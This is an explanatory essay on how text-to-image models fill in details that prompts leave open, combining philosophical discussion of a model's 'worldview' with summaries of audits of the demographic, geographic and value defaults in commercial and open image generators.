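# Whose worldview a text-to-image model encodes, and how users can impose their own

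## How does a text prompt become a picture?

A text-to-image model is a program that produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Researchers at the University of Toronto built the first modern one in 2015, and its pictures measured 32 by 32 pixels. The technique reached a wide public with DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, and then in 2022 with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) reports that the company's own products produce 4 billion images a week.

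A prompt of a few words leaves most of a picture's contents unspecified. The prompt "a teacher" doesn't give the teacher's age, the country or what the school looks like, but the picture will usually show something for each. Researchers study whose view of the world supplies these missing details and how users can supply different ones. Both questions depend on how the software turns words into pixels.

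### From words to numbers

An image generator works on numbers, so a neural network called a text encoder first converts the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Earlier systems used fairly small, fixed encoders, the best known being CLIP and T5. Many newer systems use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. This model usually has a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the developer on how to interpret the user's prompt.

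Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write the whole path in two lines:

e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's prompt, s the system prompt, f the text encoder and e the embedding. The image generator g takes the embedding and random noise, ε, and returns the picture x. The user writes only one of the three inputs, u. The developer writes s, and ε is random. Training has already fixed f and g by the time the user writes a prompt.

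Many commercial products add a step in front of all this, in which a language model rewrites the prompt and the image generator works from the new text. This is prompt revision. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for software developers, includes a small example. The original prompt asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", and the grammar leaves it open which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter. It also adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is warm, none of which the user had asked for. (Revision of this kind can also affect which people appear in a picture, not just what an otter wears.)

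According to the same guide, prompts are revised automatically, and developers can read the revised text in the data returned with the image. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* warned that customers could not switch off the rewriting in the version of DALL-E 3, an earlier model, that Microsoft hosted. It added that the rewriting varies from one request to the next, so a single prompt might lead to many different images even without the image generator's own randomness.

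Some products now do more than rephrase the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety report published alongside the model, describes a "thinking mode" in which the system reasons about a basic prompt and searches the web for material before it makes the final image. The more of this work the software does, the more of the picture's content it decides before drawing starts.

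### From noise to picture

Diffusion models are the image generators that outsiders understand best. To train one, developers take a picture with its caption, add a known amount of random noise to the picture, and have a neural network estimate the noise from the result. They adjust the network to reduce its error and repeat this with an enormous number of pictures. LAION-5B, an open collection that developers have used for this training, holds more than five billion pairs of images and texts from the web.

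Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. The network uses the embedding of the prompt to estimate which part of the image is noise. The program removes some of that noise and passes the result back to the network, and after a number of rounds a picture remains. Many models do this on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end, which saves computing time. The network relies on a statistical summary, learned in training, of how pictures with such captions tend to look; it does not look up a stored photograph of a teacher. Many pictures fit that summary, and the starting noise determines which one comes out, so the same prompt can produce different pictures.

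Left at that, the pictures tend to follow the prompt rather loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed at Google. During training they blanked out the label of some examples at random, so that one network learned to estimate the noise both with a description (the conditional estimate) and without one (the unconditional estimate). At each round of generation the program computes both and combines them:

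estimate = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

The part in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes, and w is a number that sets how strongly this difference counts. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the program uses the conditional estimate as it stands. Above 1 it exaggerates the difference, and pushes the picture further toward whatever distinguishes images with this description from images in general. (Ho and Salimans count from a different starting point, so their w is smaller by one. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the formula in the form above.)

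Raising w makes pictures match the prompt more closely and tends to make each one look better, but it also makes them less varied. In a toy example with clusters of points instead of images, *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows that guidance removes outliers and concentrates the samples in the centre of the data.

A setting that developers chose for sharper pictures can plausibly turn a moderate imbalance between groups of people into a large one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model's pictures show two groups, A and B, equally often overall, but that the word "nurse" is twice as likely to go with a picture of someone from group A. At w = 1, two thirds of the pictures for "a nurse" show group A. In the idealised theory that inspired guidance, the factor of two is raised to the power w, so at w = 3 the odds are eight to one and group A appears in 89%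 of the pictures. Trained networks follow the theory only loosely, as Ho and Salimans point out, so we shouldn't expect these exact figures from a real system.

### What companies disclose

Not every current product uses diffusion, and the public does not know whether some of the most popular ones do. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described an image generator built into the language model GPT-4o. According to the addendum, this generator is autoregressive, whereas DALL-E is a diffusion model. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, basing each piece on those before it, much as a chatbot produces text. Outsiders suspected that the generator combined the two designs. The best guess, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, was that GPT-4o made a rough draft autoregressively and a diffusion model finished it.

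OpenAI has since disclosed less. When it released Images 2.0 in April 2026, it declined to tell reporters what kind of model it used, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*. Neither the system card for that release nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* identifies the kind of model. The 2.5 card describes the safety filters in some detail and names the broad sources of the training data: publicly available material from the internet, material obtained through partners, and material from users and from the company's own trainers and researchers. These categories are too broad to show which countries or ways of life the pictures came from.

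Outsiders can study the inputs and outputs of a system like this, plus the revised prompt where the product returns it. Claims about the steps in between are mostly based on downloadable models, such as Stable Diffusion, and may not apply to it. The guidance formula describes diffusion models, and no public evidence shows whether or how ChatGPT's current image generator uses it.

### What the prompt leaves open

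Both designs use chance, so the same prompt can produce many different pictures, some far more probable than others. These possible pictures and their probabilities form a distribution, and each request draws one or a few pictures from it.

The range can reasonably be wider when the prompt leaves more unsaid, and prompts nearly always leave a lot unsaid. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) argue that any description of reasonable length must omit a great deal of visual information. One of their examples, "a man counting money in a car", doesn't specify what the banknotes look like or which side the steering wheel is on, both of which depend on the country. Another is "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet", where even what counts as a breakfast or a pet varies from place to place. Hardly anyone thinks to mention the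 light or the height of the camera, though a low camera can make a person look powerful. A prompt that leaves such things open is underspecified. "A botanist", which Park and colleagues use as a test prompt, is very underspecified because it gives only the person's occupation.

In English, "a botanist" implies no gender or age, but it is much harder to make a portrait of a botanist that implies neither, because the portrait has to show a particular face. Every image therefore includes attributes that its prompt didn't specify.

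Pictures can sometimes stay as vague as the words. Hutchinson and colleagues discuss doing this by, for instance, blurring the background, turning a figure away from the viewer or drawing a stick figure. This works for some purposes, but it is little use to someone who wants something like a photograph, and they concede that many ambiguities in language have no visual counterpart. They think it is more practical to return a varied set of pictures that together cover the possible readings of the prompt. For example, a set can show several different botanists instead of just one. Somebody still has to decide which possibilities to include and in what proportions.

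Hutchinson and colleagues expect that, without any such arrangement, a model will fall back on correlations in its training data. The result is a default, which is what the model tends to show for an attribute that the prompt leaves open. A default is a pattern across many pictures, so one picture of an elderly botanist doesn't show that the model's botanists are generally old. To find a default, one has to generate many pictures from the same prompt and count how many show the attribute in the same way. Park and colleagues made ten for each prompt, which is enough to reveal a strong tendency across many prompts but rather few for judging any single prompt.

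The intended representation is how the user wants people, places or ways of life to appear in the image. The produced representation is how they actually appear in the image or set of images the model returns. The two can differ even when the picture doesn't contradict the prompt, and they are very likely to differ when the prompt is short.

An invented example shows how quickly the gap opens. A user wants a picture of a school like the one she went to. She has five attributes in mind: the person is a teacher, stands in a classroom, is a woman, is over fifty, and has pupils who wear uniforms. She types "a teacher". Suppose that the model always shows a teacher, and that it matches the other four attributes with chances of 0.9 for the classroom, 0.5 for the woman, 0.3 for her age and 0.2 for the uniforms. If these chances are independent of one another, all five attributes come out as she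 intended in

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.027

of the images. That is 2.7%, or about one in 37. If the product returns four pictures at a time, she has roughly a one in ten chance of finding a match among the first four, and she would need 26 pictures before a match became more likely than not. All of the misses would still be correct answers to the prompt she typed, since each of them shows a teacher.

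If she adds the uniforms to her prompt, and the model always includes them and changes nothing else, the share of matching images rises fivefold, to 13.5%. That figure depends heavily on nothing else changing and on the attributes being independent. Without independence, the same four chances allow the share for her original prompt to lie anywhere between zero (for example, if uniforms appeared only on the pupils of young teachers) and 20% (if every picture with uniforms also got the rest right). Real models do link attributes. When Park and colleagues entered "A female civil engineer", the images often showed white women with blonde hair, though the prompt specified neither.

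## In what sense does an image model have a worldview?

A trained model contains many links like the one between civil engineers and blonde hair, and together they settle much of what a prompt leaves open. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) calls this the model's worldview and presents an editing tool built around the idea. It defines a worldview as a conception of the world, learned from the training data and the task, that influences the images a model makes. The paper borrows the term from the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911), who meant much more by it.

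### Dilthey's idea

Dilthey wanted to explain why philosophers had built contradictory systems since antiquity, each meant to hold for everyone, and had never settled which was right. He thought such systems grow out of the way people live, so argument alone can't decide between them.

In *Os tipos de concepção de mundo*, the Portuguese translation of a late essay, Dilthey divides a worldview into three layers. The lowest is a picture of what exists and how it fits together. The second builds on the first and is a valuation of life, a sense of which people, things and situations matter and whether they are good or bad. The third builds on the second and consists of ideals and principles of conduct. For example, someone might believe that only matter exists, conclude that pleasure is the only good, and arrange her life accordingly.

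Dilthey thought worldviews come from experience, feeling and will, and from the struggle to make sense of things like birth and death. The wish to know is only one source, and he wrote that worldviews "are not products of thought". People can hold a worldview without being aware of it. Naugle (1993), in *Wilhelm Dilthey's Doctrine of World Views and Its Relationship to Hermeneutics*, compares worldviews to grammar, which people use without noticing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), no philosophical system built on a worldview has more than relative validity.

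### Capta and arrows

De Simone and colleagues extend this to software with a small formalism:

learn(capta) → arrows

worldview = {capta, arrows}

generate(worldview, context) → output

Capta are what the learner takes in. For a person they are experiences, and for a text-to-image model they are pairs of pictures and texts. Arrows are the associations the learner forms between capta, such as the one between the word "teacher" and the look of a blackboard. The context is the situation in which the learner acts, which for a model is the prompt.

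Changing the context changes an image model's output but not its worldview, much as a person behaves more formally at a professional gathering than at dinner with friends. The worldview still limits what the model can produce. Whatever the context, the model can't make good pictures of things far outside its training data.

In the notation of the earlier formulas, the user's prompt u and the system prompt s are both context. The arrows are in the text encoder f and the image generator g. The random noise ε has no counterpart in the formalism, so "output" is best read as a distribution of possible pictures.

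Observers can't see a model's worldview directly, so they have to estimate it by prompting the model and comparing the pictures with what they expected. This is why one of the formulas includes the user's own worldview as an input to the estimate. Two people can notice different things in the same pictures, and a user will probably miss a default that matches her own assumptions. When De Simone and colleagues talked informally with users and researchers, they found that experts knew of a few conflicts, such as race and gender biases, and that novices knew of none. Users who did notice a clash often took it for a one-off mistake.

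The formalism helps classify the ways to change a picture. New training pictures change the capta, a different training procedure changes the arrows, and a reworded prompt changes only the context. Semantic guidance, which pushes generation toward a named concept without retraining, temporarily strengthens some arrows.

Its definition of a worldview is awkward, though, because it includes the capta. Two models that learned from different pictures would have different worldviews even if they responded identically to every possible prompt. It seems cleaner to treat the capta as the cause of the worldview and the arrows as the worldview itself.

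### Why "capta" and not "data"?

De Simone and colleagues prefer the word "capta" (Latin for "things taken") to "data" ("things given") because it implies that somebody decided what was worth capturing.

DAIR's *Every dataset has a perspective*, a 2025 booklet by Pauline Wee and Dylan Baker, illustrates such decisions with a single tree. One record might read "spruce, adult, healthy". Another might list its edible tips, firewood and medicinal needles, a third might give its height and weight, and a fourth might describe it as a premium-grade Christmas tree worth $250 to $300. All four could be accurate, but what a program learned about the tree would depend on which one it was trained on.

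Baker had made the argument earlier in Google PAIR's *Datasets Have Worldviews*, a 2022 interactive essay that De Simone and colleagues cite as a precedent. It shows a photograph of the Seattle skyline with boxes drawn around parts of it. In one version the boxes have ordinary labels like "building" and "tree", and in another the same boxes have labels like "plant, non medicinal" and "structure, nonreligious". Most readers find the second set odd only because they don't usually sort the world that way. Captions serve as the labels for a text-to-image model. If most photographs of spruces had captions about Christmas, the model would tend to connect spruces with Christmas.

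The word "taken" suggests more care than anyone exercised. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* calculates that looking at every image in LAION-5B for ten seconds would take one person 1,584 years. People decided to crawl the web and chose a filter, and software picked most of the images. Those people are responsible for choosing the filter, but they may have had little idea what it would let in.

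### Is it the right word?

An image model has something like the lowest of Dilthey's three layers, since it has learned which things go together in pictures. The other two are hard to find. As far as anyone can tell, nothing goes better or worse for a model when it draws one kind of breakfast instead of another, and it has no life to conduct. De Simone and colleagues define a worldview as a set of beliefs, values and concepts, but none of their formulas includes a term for values.

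Dilthey's people have something at stake even when they are unaware of their values, so comparing the model to them doesn't show that it has values. But a prompt such as "a beautiful house" or "a successful man" calls for a value judgment, and the model has to return a particular house or man. Its pictures therefore rank ways of life, even if nothing inside the model cares about the ranking. The values came from the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions. Dilthey similarly held that artistic creation in itself has nothing in common with a worldview, and that a work becomes connected to one only through the artist's life. By that standard, a generated picture could express the worldviews of the people behind the training data, but not one belonging to the model.

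Those people are numerous, and they disagree. Dilthey also insisted that worldviews are "not aggregates, but formations", meaning that their parts belong together. It is therefore unclear why a blend of millions of strangers' pictures should count as a perspective.

One answer is that a blend has definite proportions, which can be very lopsided. Google Design's *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset* describes more than 115,000 drawings of shoes, in which one sneaker-like style was overwhelmingly common. Although the drawings came from many people, a neural network trained on them learned to recognise only that style as a shoe. This network recognised drawings and didn't make them, but an image generator also learns from what is common.

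This answer doesn't show that the resulting perspective is anybody's. Suppose (an invented case) that a model learns from three equally large collections of wedding photographs:

- a white dress, outdoors, few guests
- a white dress, indoors, many guests
- a red dress, outdoors, many guests

The attributes "white", "outdoors" and "many guests" each appear in two of the three collections. A model that learned the attributes separately would most often show a large outdoor wedding with a white dress, a combination that none of the collections contains. Real models also learn combinations, so they should avoid many such hybrids, though probably not all. Some defaults may therefore reflect nobody's worldview.

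Another worry is that a model may lack a stable worldview, since its pictures can change with the wording or language of the prompt. De Simone and colleagues can attribute such changes to context, but if every change in the output is explained this way, no output could ever show that a model lacks a stable worldview. A fairer test would use prompts that speakers regard as equivalent. If "a doctor" gave mostly men and "a physician" mostly women, it would be misleading to speak of the model's view of doctors, because the model would associate the two words with different genders. Differences between languages are harder to interpret. A prompt in Japanese is some evidence that the user wants a Japanese setting, so a model that supplies one may just be interpreting the request sensibly.

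Commercial products complicate this further, because a company can change the images its product makes by editing the system prompt or rewriting users' prompts, without retraining the image generator. An outsider who tests such a product estimates the worldview of the whole system and can't easily tell which part is responsible.

Perhaps the most serious objection to saying that a model has a worldview is political. The sentence "The model thinks nurses are women" doesn't mention anyone responsible for what the model produces. In *Situated Knowledges*, an essay on objectivity and feminism, Haraway (1988) argues against "unlocatable, and so irresponsible" knowledge claims, meaning those nobody has to answer for. Claims about a model's worldview could easily become claims of this kind.

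The word "capta" should guard against that, but the formalism leaves out who does the selecting. A person learns from what she has selected from her own experience, whereas a model learns from what its designers selected, and learn(capta) doesn't include the designers. One could add a line such as take(people, world) → capta. Answering the questions in Google PAIR's essay, including who collected the data, why, and who paid, would fill it in.

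A weaker claim can meet these objections fairly easily. On a deflationary reading, a model's worldview is only a stable disposition to fill gaps in prompts in certain ways. Glass is fragile even when nobody drops it, and a model can likewise be disposed to show young teachers before anyone has asked for a teacher. This reading doesn't require the model to have beliefs or values, and the disposition needn't match any person's outlook.

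Used this way, "worldview" may add nothing to "defaults". A loaded die also has a stable disposition, and nobody says it has a worldview. The term is useful if a model's defaults on different subjects are related, for instance if the breakfasts, weddings and streets it depicts all tend to come from the same few countries. Knowing one default would then help to predict the others, which at least distantly resembles what Dilthey meant by a formation. If the defaults were unrelated, "a list of habits" would be more accurate. Researchers would have to find out which description fits, and the answer could differ from model to model.

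### Worldview, bias, stereotype and error

People who complain about a picture often use these words interchangeably. A prompt such as "a family eating breakfast at home" can keep them apart. (All the figures are invented.)

Suppose one picture in a thousand shows the family eating on a railway platform. That is an error, because the prompt puts them at home. It's too rare to be a default, and it implies nothing about any group of people.

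Now suppose that the family sits on chairs in 95% of the pictures and on the floor in the rest. Every picture fits the prompt, and none caricatures anyone. This is a default, and so a small part of the model's worldview. A bias is a systematic departure from a baseline, so whether this default is also a bias depends on which baseline is used. The bias is zero relative to a country where 95% of families use chairs at breakfast, but it would be 25 percentage points relative to the whole world if the worldwide share were 70%.

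A model can be biased even without a default. If it shows chairs in exactly half of its pictures, it has no tendency either way, but it is still off by 45 points when measured against that same country.

The categories used to measure bias matter as much as the baseline. Google PAIR's essay illustrates this with a toy program that labels shapes as shaded or unshaded and gets some of them wrong. The reader checks whether the mistakes fall mainly on circles, triangles or rectangles, then changes the rule for classifying lumpy shapes or picks different categories. The mistakes stay the same, but the program's apparent bias changes with the grouping.

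A stereotype is a fixed, simplified idea of what the members of a group are like. If a user asks for "a Frenchman in a beret eating a baguette for breakfast" and gets one, the picture is a stereotype but not an error. It isn't evidence of a default or a bias either, because the user specified the beret, and one such picture doesn't show how often the model would add a beret unprompted. If the model adds a beret whenever a prompt mentions a Frenchman, the stereotype has become a default, and also a bias relative to what men in France wear.

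The distinction matters in practice because retrying will nearly always remove the railway platform, while a user who wants the family on the floor, mistakes the chairs for a glitch and keeps retrying will need 20 attempts on average.

### Could a model have no worldview?

Google PAIR asserts in its essay that there is no "view from nowhere", a phrase best known as the title of a book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In his earlier lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) describes how people try to reach such a view. They step back from their current view and form a new one, in which the old view is one more part of the world to explain.

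With physical objects, this happens in stages. People first realise that objects cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies. They then infer that the objects have a nature of their own, which needn't resemble the perceptions. Finally, they try to describe that nature without mentioning how anything looks, feels, smells, tastes or sounds. Physics has made great progress this way, but a picture can't give that last kind of description because it can only show how things look.

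That argument establishes only that every picture has a viewpoint in the camera's sense. To extend it to the cultural sense, we have to add that a picture of breakfast must contain some particular food. A developer who tries to stay neutral by spreading the pictures evenly over all the possibilities still has to choose what to spread them over, and more than one choice is even-handed. Suppose a world has two countries with different breakfasts, one with 10 million inhabitants and the other with 90 million. Giving each country an equal share would put the smaller country's breakfast in 50% of the pictures, while giving each person an equal share would put it in 10%.

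Haraway would recognise the attempt as relativism, which she describes as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She classes relativism with the "god trick", her term for the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere.

Neither writer concludes that all views are equally good. Haraway wants faithful accounts of a real world, and thinks people get them from partial positions they can answer for. Nagel values detachment more than she does, but he too thinks it has limits when the subject is minds. In that case, stepping back means treating one's own perspective as one among many while remembering that all of them are perspectives.

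When asked for a picture of breakfast, a product could return several breakfasts, each labelled with a place, or ask the user which country she has in mind. Either would make the model's defaults less narrow or easier to see. The model would still need some defaults because, as Hutchinson and colleagues argued, no description of reasonable length can specify everything in an image.

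## Whose worldview do the models show when the prompt does not specify one?

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, examined what kind of person two commercial products depict by default. The products were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (nicknamed Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood on 28 January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Balestri sent each prompt to each product 400 times, which made 3,200 pictures, and used software to estimate the race, gender and age of the main face in each.

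The software labelled 96.4% of the people white (95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT). It labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 people Black or Asian, while it labelled 38 of GPT's people Black and 6 Asian. Nearly everyone looked like a young adult, with a mean estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

On gender the products went in opposite directions. Women made up 93.7% of Gemini's people, and men made up 70.6% of GPT's. The share of men also varied with the prompt:

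| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

"Someone" reversed GPT's default. The overall figure of 70.6% is the average of the four rows, so it depends heavily on which prompts Balestri chose. Without "someone", it would have been 85%. With only "a person" and "someone", it would have been 46%, and an auditor might have reported that the product was nearly balanced.

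These results suggest that image models don't share one worldview. Gemini and GPT have the same defaults for race and roughly the same defaults for age, but opposite defaults for gender. When tested for a stable worldview with prompts that speakers regard as equivalent, Gemini passes for both race and gender, but GPT passes only for race.

Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an older male default, but the audit doesn't test that explanation. OpenAI has since released GPT Image 2, whose default may be different.

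### What can a face classifier measure?

The labels came from DeepFace, a free software package that estimates attributes from a photograph of a face. A generated person has no ancestry or gender identity, so the software can only estimate how the face would look to viewers, using two genders and a few racial categories. Balestri accepts these limits and treats the labels as consistent stand-ins for appearance.

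Even as estimates of appearance, the labels can be systematically wrong. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit that Balestri cites, found that commercial gender classifiers were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. Similar errors could inflate the figure for white people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that viewers would call 90% of the people white. A classifier that labelled all of those people white, along with six in ten of the others, would report 96%. Balestri reports no check of the labels against human viewers, so the exact figure is less trustworthy than the general finding of a large white majority.

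Comparisons between these results are more reliable than the absolute figures. For classifier error alone to produce the gender gap, the classifier would have to mistake men for women in Gemini's pictures and women for men in GPT's. The reversal with "someone" is also more reliable than the absolute figures, because the results differed greatly between words even though the product and classifier stayed the same.

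Balestri also measured skin tone directly. The method corrects for the colour of the lighting, masks out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, and matches the remaining skin to the nearest tone on a standard scale. On the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10, skin tone for the prompt "a person" averaged 5.1 in Gemini's pictures and 3.5 in GPT's. On the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun, 71% of the people Gemini generated for that prompt were type III or darker, compared with 6% of GPT's.

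Yet DeepFace labelled only 65 of Gemini's 1,600 people anything other than white. Even if all 65 came from the prompt "a person", more than half of the 400 people for that prompt were both "white" and type III or darker. Race and skin tone are different things, so the two measurements don't conflict, but the phrase "default white" covers two groups of people who look rather different. Gemini's people varied more in skin tone, but only GPT drew any people whom DeepFace labelled Black. Make-up may explain some of the difference in tone. Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush, which the method measures as darker skin, and Gemini drew far more women than GPT.

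### Markedness

Linguists call a category unmarked when people assume it without being told, and marked when speakers have to name it. People say "a male nurse" much more often than "a female nurse", so women are the unmarked case for that job. Sociologists have extended this idea, called markedness, to groups such as white people and men, whom many societies treat as the default.

In a 2022 study that Balestri summarises, Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan looked for the pattern in CLIP, the program that earlier image generators used to encode prompts. CLIP matched white and male faces more readily to the label "person", and other faces more readily to labels that named race or gender. But CLIP was matching words to existing faces, while an image generator makes new ones. The male part of the pattern doesn't always carry over, since Gemini's "persons" are almost entirely female.

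Markedness can also affect who gets the leading role in a picture. *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (Ferreira, 2025) reports an experiment from 2024, when ChatGPT still made its pictures with DALL-E 3. ChatGPT wrote short scenes about judges, pastors, poets and rappers without stating anyone's gender or race, and then illustrated them. The main character was white in 72 of the 80 pictures and a man in 76. Women were the main character in only 4, but appeared in the background of 60. Counting every face would therefore have made the pictures look much more balanced than counting only the main characters. The sample is small and one person did all the coding, but these limitations can't easily explain so large a gap between women's leading and background roles.

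Countries can be marked or unmarked too. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied the rewritten prompts of DALL-E 3 (in January 2025), Google's Imagen 4 (in March 2026) and GPT Image 1.5 (in April 2026). They took 280 everyday prompts such as "a living room" and compared the rewritten text with the rewritten text for the same scene in a named country. Their markedness score is

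score = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

where e₀ and e₁ are embeddings of the two rewritten texts and cos is their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way. A score near zero therefore means that naming the country changed little.

The United States had the lowest score of all the places Urman and colleagues tested, meaning its images were closest to those generated with no stated location. They point out that a high score isn't a fault, since a living room in Italy ought to differ from one with no stated location. The prompts without a country were all in English, while most prompts with a country were in another language, so some of the distance for those countries may come from the change of language.

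### Where are the houses and streets?

In an earlier study, *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to score how well pictures from DALL-E 2 and an early Stable Diffusion reflected their own surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). The pictures showed ten common things, such as a house, a wedding and a kitchen. Half of the prompts named the rater's country and half named no country.

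For prompts without a country, the average score was 2.39. The United States came first with 3.35 and India second with 3.24, and no other country reached 3. Greece (1.94) and Japan (1.95) came last. Naming the country raised the average to 3.49.

Comparing raw scores between countries is risky because people in different places may use a five-point scale differently. Measuring how much a country's score rises when the prompt names it partly avoids this problem, since the same raters gave both scores. The gain was smallest for the United States, at 0.19 points, and largest for Japan, at 1.60. India gained 0.50. Three years later, Urman and colleagues used different products and a different method and also found that adding "in the United States" made the least difference.

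India's high ranking is a reason not to call the default simply "Western". Basu, Babu and Pruthi found no correlation between a country's score and its income per person (−0.03), but a fairly strong one with its population (0.64). The United States and India, the two most populous countries in the sample, also have the two highest scores, so they may account for much of the correlation with population. The researchers approached residents of 88 countries, but most workers on the crowdsourcing sites came from only a few of them. The final sample of 27 countries includes 15 from Europe and one from Africa, and it leaves out China, Indonesia and Nigeria, so the lack of correlation with income is weak evidence about the world as a whole.

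National scores also hide differences within a country. *AI's Regimes of Representation (2023)*, a study with 36 participants from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, reports that a model prompted for "Indian food" returned only dishes that participants associated with North India. A user from South India who adds her country to the prompt may therefore only replace the model's general default with a North Indian one.

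Some of these second-level defaults are about wealth. For *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) generated 160,000 pictures of ten everyday things in 16 named countries, using four downloadable models (FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion). A vision-language model (a chatbot-style program that can also read pictures) rated how affluent and how well maintained everything looked. It rated India, Nigeria and Colombia as poorer and more worn than the United States, Britain and Japan. Cars were on dirt or gravel roads in 77% of the pictures for Nigeria, and on paved roads in 85% of those for the United States. The model's ratings agreed fairly well with those of people from the countries pictured (a correlation of 0.76 for affluence), although the researchers couldn't find enough raters from Nigeria to include it in that check.

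### What does a successful person look like?

Whenever a prompt contains a word like "successful", a model has to make assumptions about how to live, which are harder to count than people and places. In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) took 70 values, most of them from a standard psychological list, and wrote a positive and a negative prompt for each, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". They made 50 pictures for each of the 140 prompts with each of four models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2 9B, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image), or 28,000 pictures in total.

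A vision-language model described the people, clothes, objects, setting and action in every picture. A clustering program grouped similar descriptions into 121 scenes, such as a man in a suit at an office desk. A language model then sorted these scenes into 56 broader situations, such as office work. A man and a woman at similar desks therefore count as two scenes but one situation.

To measure how varied a set of pictures is, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues use a formula that ecologists also use to measure the diversity of species:

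breadth = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of pictures that show a particular scene. If three scenes have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, and the breadth is 1 / 0.54 = 1.85. This set is about as varied as one split evenly between two scenes. Three equal shares would give exactly 3. Squaring makes common scenes count for much more than rare ones, so a few unusual pictures can't make a repetitive model look varied.

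For the positive prompts, the average breadth was 4.69 scenes and 3.50 situations, out of a possible 50. Pictures of success were among the narrowest. A man in a suit, sitting at a desk in an office, accounted for 62.8% of them. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 62.0%.)

The models behind that average differed widely. For "a successful person", FLUX.2 had a breadth of 1.00, so all 50 of its pictures must have shown the same scene. That scene must have been the man at the desk, because otherwise the overall average would be lower. Stable Diffusion 3.5, the older model, had a breadth of 6.72, so no scene can have made up more than 39% of its pictures. It was also the more varied model across the values as a whole.

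The pictures of pleasure looked different but also covered a rather narrow range. The three most common scenes, which made up 57.8% of these pictures, were women in swimwear on a beach, women in silk robes with wine, and women drinking cocktails by the sea. Across all the positive values, 91.4% of the pictures showed non-elderly adults, and only 1.7% contained signs of practical or service work, such as aprons or lab coats.

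Men made up 81.2% of the successful people. Gemini was one of the four models, so even if the other three had drawn only men, about a quarter of Gemini's successful people must have been men. In Balestri's audit, the same model drew a man for "a person" 1% of the time. The two studies used different software to label the faces and slightly different prompts, but this is a big difference for one added word. Gemini seems to default to women when the prompt just says "person", and to do so less when the person is described as successful.

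Some of the patterns could come from the wording of the prompts. For positive values, 89% of the pictures showed somebody alone, which isn't very surprising when the prompt is "a successful person". De Rosa Palmini and colleagues therefore also tried prompts such as "an image representing success". The share of solitary figures fell from 90.4% to 78.4%, so the wording explains part of the pattern but apparently not most of it.

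### Are people any more varied?

To test whether the narrow set of pictures reflects a narrow idea that people share, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues used an older survey in which 441 people in Britain and India listed typical situations where they considered a given value important. The survey covered 21 of the values. The researchers sorted the answers into situations in the same way as the pictures, and repeatedly drew samples of 50 answers to match the 50 pictures per model. The human answers had an average breadth of 15.20 situations, against 3.46 for the models.

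The models showed fewer situations on average than people mentioned for all 21 values. The gap was smallest for "a varied life", with 10.59 situations for people and 6.23 for the models. For success, people mentioned athletic training (11.9% of answers), exams (8.0%), career advancement (5.3%) and many other things, while office work made up 70.2% of the models' pictures.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The survey asked each person for several situations per value, which encourages varied answers, whereas a model generates each picture independently. People were also asked for situations in which success matters to them, which is a different task from portraying a successful person. If the 441 people had each drawn one successful person, many might have drawn someone in a suit. A group also tends to be more varied than any one of its members, so the result doesn't show that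 a model is narrower than a typical individual. It is still evidence against the claim that the man at the desk is what success means to everyone.

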